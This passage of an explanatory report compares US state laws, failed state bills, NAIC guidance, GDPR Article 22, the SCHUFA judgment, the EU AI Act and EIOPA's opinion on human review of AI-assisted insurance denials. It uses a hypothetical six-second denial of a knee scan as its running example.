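Indiana also prohibits downcoding based only on the diagnosis code and lets doctors appeal similar cases in batches. The act bars doctors from using AI to submit a claim unless a person involved in preparing it has reviewed it. But for a prior authorization denial like the one for the knee scan, the act only requires the insurer to disclose its use of AI.

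### Georgia: a reviewer whom AI may not overrule

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) bars an AI system from issuing a denial until a person "conducts a utilization review in which a clinical peer participates". The software may not "supersede the judgment" of that peer. The bill became Act 411 on May 5, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

An earlier version, Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*, prohibited denials based solely on AI. The final wording is better in one way because it clearly requires review before the patient receives the denial. But "participates" is a weak word, and the surgeon in the example arguably participated by clicking. The software also did not supersede her judgment, since she never disagreed with it.

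The rule would help a reviewer who wanted to approve the scan but whose employer followed the software's denial instead. It would help much less when the reviewer has formed no judgment of her own, as with Cigna's PxDx denials.

Kay Kirkpatrick, the retired orthopedic surgeon who sponsored the bill, told WSB-TV that there "needs to be a human review of the information" before an insurer turns down a treatment. A court that interpreted the law this way might decide that reading a one-line summary was not a review, but the insurer could reasonably argue that it was.

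### Utah: independent medical judgment

Utah regulates how the reviewer decides more directly. The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires the person who denies a request on medical grounds to exercise "independent medical judgment" and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source. In an article for Deseret News (2026), a sponsor of the bill contrasted this judgment with "automated screening or unchecked recommendations".

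The surgeon in the example seems to have broken this law, because she relied on the software's summary alone and made no medical assessment. The law has an exception for a reviewer who doesn't know the patient's condition and consults a specialist before deciding. That reviewer doesn't have to exercise independent medical judgment, but still may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

The law doesn't define independence. It could mean that the reviewer forms her opinion before she sees the recommendation, as at the Dutch company that hides fraud scores from its investigators. It could also mean only that she reads the recommendation and sincerely agrees with it. Utah doesn't require insurers to hide recommendations, so an insurer would probably prefer the second interpretation.

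A violation could also be hard to prove. Utah insurers must report how many requests they deny, how many they approve after an appeal and how long they take to decide, counted from the day they receive a request. If the knee request waited three days and the surgeon then spent six seconds on it, the insurer would report three days.

### California and Washington: what the reviewer must consider

California's SB 1120, known as the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. The text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) bans software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician who is competent in the relevant field may decide whether care is necessary. She must do so by "reviewing and considering" three things:

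- the recommendation of the doctor who made the request
- the patient's medical history, "as applicable"
- the patient's individual circumstances.

The surgeon reviewed none of these, so the denial appears to be illegal in California even though she was qualified to make it. The insurer might argue that the summary was enough, or that the history was not "applicable" to a simple question about therapy. Both arguments seem weak because the answer to that question was in the therapist's note.

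California also requires the software to consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and doesn't allow it to base its determination solely on data about a group. A tool like nH Predict, which compares a patient with millions of others, would therefore also need information about the individual. The law refers to the software's "determination" even though it forbids software to deny care. The most sensible reading is that the software may recommend a denial if a clinician really makes the decision.

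The denial letter to the patient's doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision. This makes that professional easier to hold to account and gives the patient's doctor a quick way to point out any mistake.

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) sets nearly the same standard for the reviewer, and the surgeon would not meet it for the same reasons. It lets algorithms approve requests but requires human review before care is denied on medical grounds. The state insurance commissioner can audit an insurer's policies and procedures for using AI.

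Denial letters in Washington must list the credentials and specialty of the clinician who had "oversight" of the decision. A patient who reads that an orthopedic surgeon was involved, for example, might trust the denial more than they should. The word "oversight" might also allow an insurer to list a supervisor instead of the person who reviewed the case.

The bill's sponsor, Tina Orwall, said that physicians should make these decisions because they have taken an oath to do no harm, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). But Cigna's medical directors were doctors too, so the law's list of what the reviewer must consider is probably more useful than its requirement that the reviewer be a clinician.

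From October 2026, insurers with at least 1% of the state's health premiums must report each year what percentage of their denials AI "aided". A reported figure of 60% could include some denials that reviewers studied for half an hour and others they approved in six seconds. The commissioner would learn how widely the insurer uses AI, but not how often reviewers disagree with the AI.

### Denials and patients outside these laws

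The laws in Iowa, Utah and Washington focus on requests for approval before treatment. PxDx was used to refuse payment after treatment, so similar denials might fall outside these laws. California's law covers reviews before, during and after treatment.

Whether a law applies can also depend on the kind of software. PxDx, which compared codes with a list, may not count as AI in every state. California's law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool". Washington's defines AI as machine learning and related technologies, but its human review requirement also applies to algorithms.

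State laws may not help people with Medicare Advantage. In the lawsuit over nH Predict, a judge held that federal law overrode several of the patients' claims against UnitedHealth.

### Bills that failed in Oklahoma, Florida and Louisiana

Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would have prevented AI from making the final decision unless a "qualified human professional" had reviewed the case first. But the bill did not require the professional to use independent judgment and did not prohibit her from relying on the AI's output, according to the survey on Mondaq, so it would probably have allowed the six-second denial.

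Oklahoma doesn't appear to have enacted the bill. FastDemocracy's *HB 3675* (2026) shows a referral to the House Rules Committee on February 11 and no votes. Metriarch's *Failed to Progress* lists the bill among those that did not advance. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) still described it as pending on July 2 but reported no further action.

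Florida's House Bill 527 would have banned insurers, workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organizations from using AI as the sole basis for denying or reducing a claim, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). Qualified people would have had to make those decisions. The bill would have covered much more than health insurance.

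Florida's HB 527 never became law, though some software vendors have described it as law. The House passed it 108 to 0 on March 5, 2026, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026). A related Senate bill died in another committee the same day.

According to AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026), the Florida reviewer would have had to examine the claim independently, apply the policy's terms and confirm any AI recommendation. The surgeon in the example did not do this. Insurers would also have had to state that AI was not the only factor in a denial. The insurer in the example might well have made that statement, and the patient could not easily have checked it.

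A Louisiana bill would have required a physician who had "personally reviewed the medical record" to sign each denial and take responsibility for the clinical judgment, according to the Louisiana Legislature's text. That requirement would have been harder to meet with a click, and the surgeon could not have honestly signed the knee denial. The Louisiana Senate withdrew the bill on May 28, 2026, according to National Law Review.

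### The NAIC's position and its pilot

In December 2023, the NAIC issued a model bulletin that individual states can adopt as guidance. In it, the NAIC reminds insurers that existing insurance law applies to decisions they make with AI, and asks them to keep a written program for governing their AI systems, with controls that suit the risk. It doesn't ask for a person to make every decision.

Under the bulletin, how strict those controls should be depends partly on how much a person is involved in the final decision. This is reasonable if the involvement is real. But the insurer in the example could cite its surgeon to justify lighter controls, even though her six-second approvals are a reason for stricter ones.

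In 2026 the NAIC began to test a tool whose main purpose is to help state regulators decide whether an insurer's use of AI needs closer investigation. Regulators also want it to address bias and "drift", in which a model becomes less accurate over time. Bailey reports that 12 states joined the pilot. Of the six states in the table, only California and Iowa joined.

Nearly a third of the health insurers in the NAIC's survey did not regularly test their models for bias or discrimination, according to Bailey. The NAIC planned to revise the tool in September and October and expected to adopt it in November 2026.

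The tool could help a regulator identify the insurer in the example, especially if examiners asked for override rates and review times. But it evaluates how an insurer manages its systems, so it would not reverse the patient's denial.

### Insurers' objections

AIF, a Florida business association, opposed House Bill 527, but no member of the House voted against it. One objection to such laws is their cost, and a former Cigna executive also cited cost in defence of PxDx.

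Suppose an insurer issues 50,000 medical denials a year and pays its reviewing doctors $150 an hour. The cost of their time is

six seconds each: 50,000 × 6 ÷ 3,600 = 83 hours, or $12,500
ten minutes each: 50,000 × 10 ÷ 60 = 8,333 hours, or $1.25 million.

The longer reviews cost $25 per denial. This is small compared with the price of an operation, but more than an insurer would save by refusing a $20 blood test. The insurer might therefore approve the blood test automatically. Patients who needed the test would benefit, but premiums would also have to cover some unnecessary tests.

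Insurers can also reasonably worry about delay. Iowa will require reviewers in the same or a similar specialty, and few may be available for a rare disease. In Washington, an insurer generally has three calendar days, excluding holidays, to decide a standard electronic request once it has the necessary information. An insurer with too few reviewers may meet the deadline by having each work faster, which could bring back the short reviews the law was meant to prevent.

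Differences among state laws add further costs. An insurer that operates in both Georgia and California could use California's stricter procedure everywhere or maintain two systems. States adopted 280 AI measures of all kinds in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026).

The federal government also objects to varied state rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that calls for challenges to state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to bring them. Claims Journal doesn't report a challenge to any of the health insurance laws. The order doesn't repeal those laws, so insurers still have to comply with them.

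### Penalties and enforcement

California's health plan regulator can impose a penalty for each failure to meet the law's requirements and must check compliance during its regular inspections. A wilful violation by a health care service plan is a crime (California Legislature, 2025). Iowa can apply its existing penalties for unfair insurance practices and can suspend a company's authority to conduct reviews if it finds a pattern of violations.

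Public evidence that anyone has used these powers against AI-assisted denials is hard to find. Neither the survey on Mondaq nor the one in National Law Review reports a penalty. Georgia's and Utah's laws don't apply until 2027, so no penalties would be expected there yet. The lack of reported penalties is a little more surprising in California, where the law has been in force since the start of 2025, though a regulator might still be investigating or might have resolved a problem privately.

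The six-second denial would be hard to detect from the letter alone, because the letter might contain a detailed clinical explanation written by the software. An investigator would want a log showing when the surgeon opened the case, whether she opened the medical record and when she clicked. The states' rules on AI don't appear to require insurers to keep such a log. Keeping one would cost little, because software that sends cases to reviewers can easily record these events.

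### Article 22 of the GDPR

In the European Union, the patient's best argument would come from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An insurer may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the customer explicitly consents. If the decisions use health data, the insurer generally needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

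When an insurer relies on the contract or on consent to justify an automated decision, the customer can ask for a person to intervene, can give her own view and can contest the decision. Article 22 therefore allows some decisions to be made without a person, who becomes involved afterwards if the customer asks.

Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Without these guidelines, the word "solely" could have created the same problem as in Iowa.

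The surgeon had the authority and the competence, but she ignored the medical record, so under the guidelines the denial would probably count as fully automated. The patient could then demand a new review and point out the therapist's note. But the patient would first have to suspect that the surgeon's review was a formality, and the denial letter would give her little reason to suspect that.

### The SCHUFA judgment

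On December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it explained only in general terms how it calculated scores. The company argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman would have been less protected, because SCHUFA could have denied making a decision and the lender might not have known how the score worked.

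The judgment matters to insurers because many buy scores from other companies. Suppose an outside company supplied the software that marked the knee scan as unnecessary, and the insurer's doctors followed the software in 990 of every 1,000 cases. The patient could argue that the outside company made the decision when its software marked the scan, before the surgeon saw the file. Even a longer review by the surgeon might not defeat this argument if the insurer's doctors almost always followed the software.

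The Court did not set a percentage at which a company "draws strongly" on a score. An insurer whose doctors usually agree with the software could strengthen its defence by showing that they read the records and changed the result when the records contradicted the software. A target for staying within 1% of the software's prediction, like the one naviHealth reportedly gave its staff, would strengthen the patient's case.

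It is less clear how the judgment applies when an insurer calculates the score itself. The gap that worried the Court is smaller then, because the same company knows how the score works and makes the final decision. The patient could still rely on the guidelines about token review.

If a high fraud score leads an insurer to refuse a claim in nearly every case, the SCHUFA reasoning seems to apply. If the score only sends the claim to an investigator who often clears people, it has less influence over the result, so the customer would have to argue that the delay and questioning were themselves a significant effect.

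### The AI Act and insurance

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not systems that price car or home insurance or, in general, those that handle private insurance claims. The software that rejected the knee scan would therefore probably not be high-risk, although a mistake could delay the patient's treatment.

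Claims fraud software is normally outside the high-risk category too. The list explicitly excepts systems that detect financial fraud, but this exception is part of the entry on credit scoring. The Act's preamble adds that systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk. A system that checks life insurance applications for false statements is harder to classify if its output also affects the price.

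The Act exempts some systems that perform preparatory or narrow procedural tasks, but not systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate things such as health or behaviour. Pricing software that estimates an applicant's risk usually does this, so it usually does not qualify for the exemption, even if it only prepares the file for an underwriter.

Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that this person be able to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the company using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

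Suppose the same surgeon also reviews life insurance applications. The software recommends charging a man 60% more because of an old heart problem, and she approves the price in six seconds without reading his cardiologist's report. If she has the training and a button to reject the recommendation, the system's design may comply with Article 14. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for her review or expressly require her to read the report. But a regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that speed, and that an insurer that gives her hundreds of cases an hour has not given her enough support.

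Under the Act, the insurer must tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist in decisions about him. If the decision significantly affects him, he can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. He might then learn that the old heart problem raised his price, and could send a newer report.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law moved the date for this part of the list to December 2, 2027. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review. Until the duties begin, applicants will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing insurance law.

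### EIOPA's 2025 opinion

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) coordinates national insurance supervisors. In August 2025 it published an opinion on insurers' use of AI systems that fall outside the AI Act's prohibited and high-risk categories. The opinion can therefore cover claims software and car insurance pricing.

EIOPA's opinion explains to supervisors how they should apply existing insurance law to AI. It creates no new legal duties. EIOPA expects insurers to assess how much harm a system could do and match their controls to that risk. The controls include human oversight, good data, records, explanations, and checks on accuracy and security.

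A supervisor who followed the opinion would have good reason to question the knee denial. Refusing medical care can do serious harm, so the insurer should have stronger oversight here than for software that sorts its mail. The supervisor could ask how the insurer trained the surgeon, how many cases it gave her and whether anyone rechecked her denials. But the opinion doesn't require the surgeon to open the medical record, as California's law effectively does, and it gives the patient no new right to have the denial overturned.

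Two years after publishing the opinion, EIOPA plans to examine how national supervisors are applying it. That would be in August 2027, about four months before the AI Act's duties for life and health insurance pricing are due to begin.
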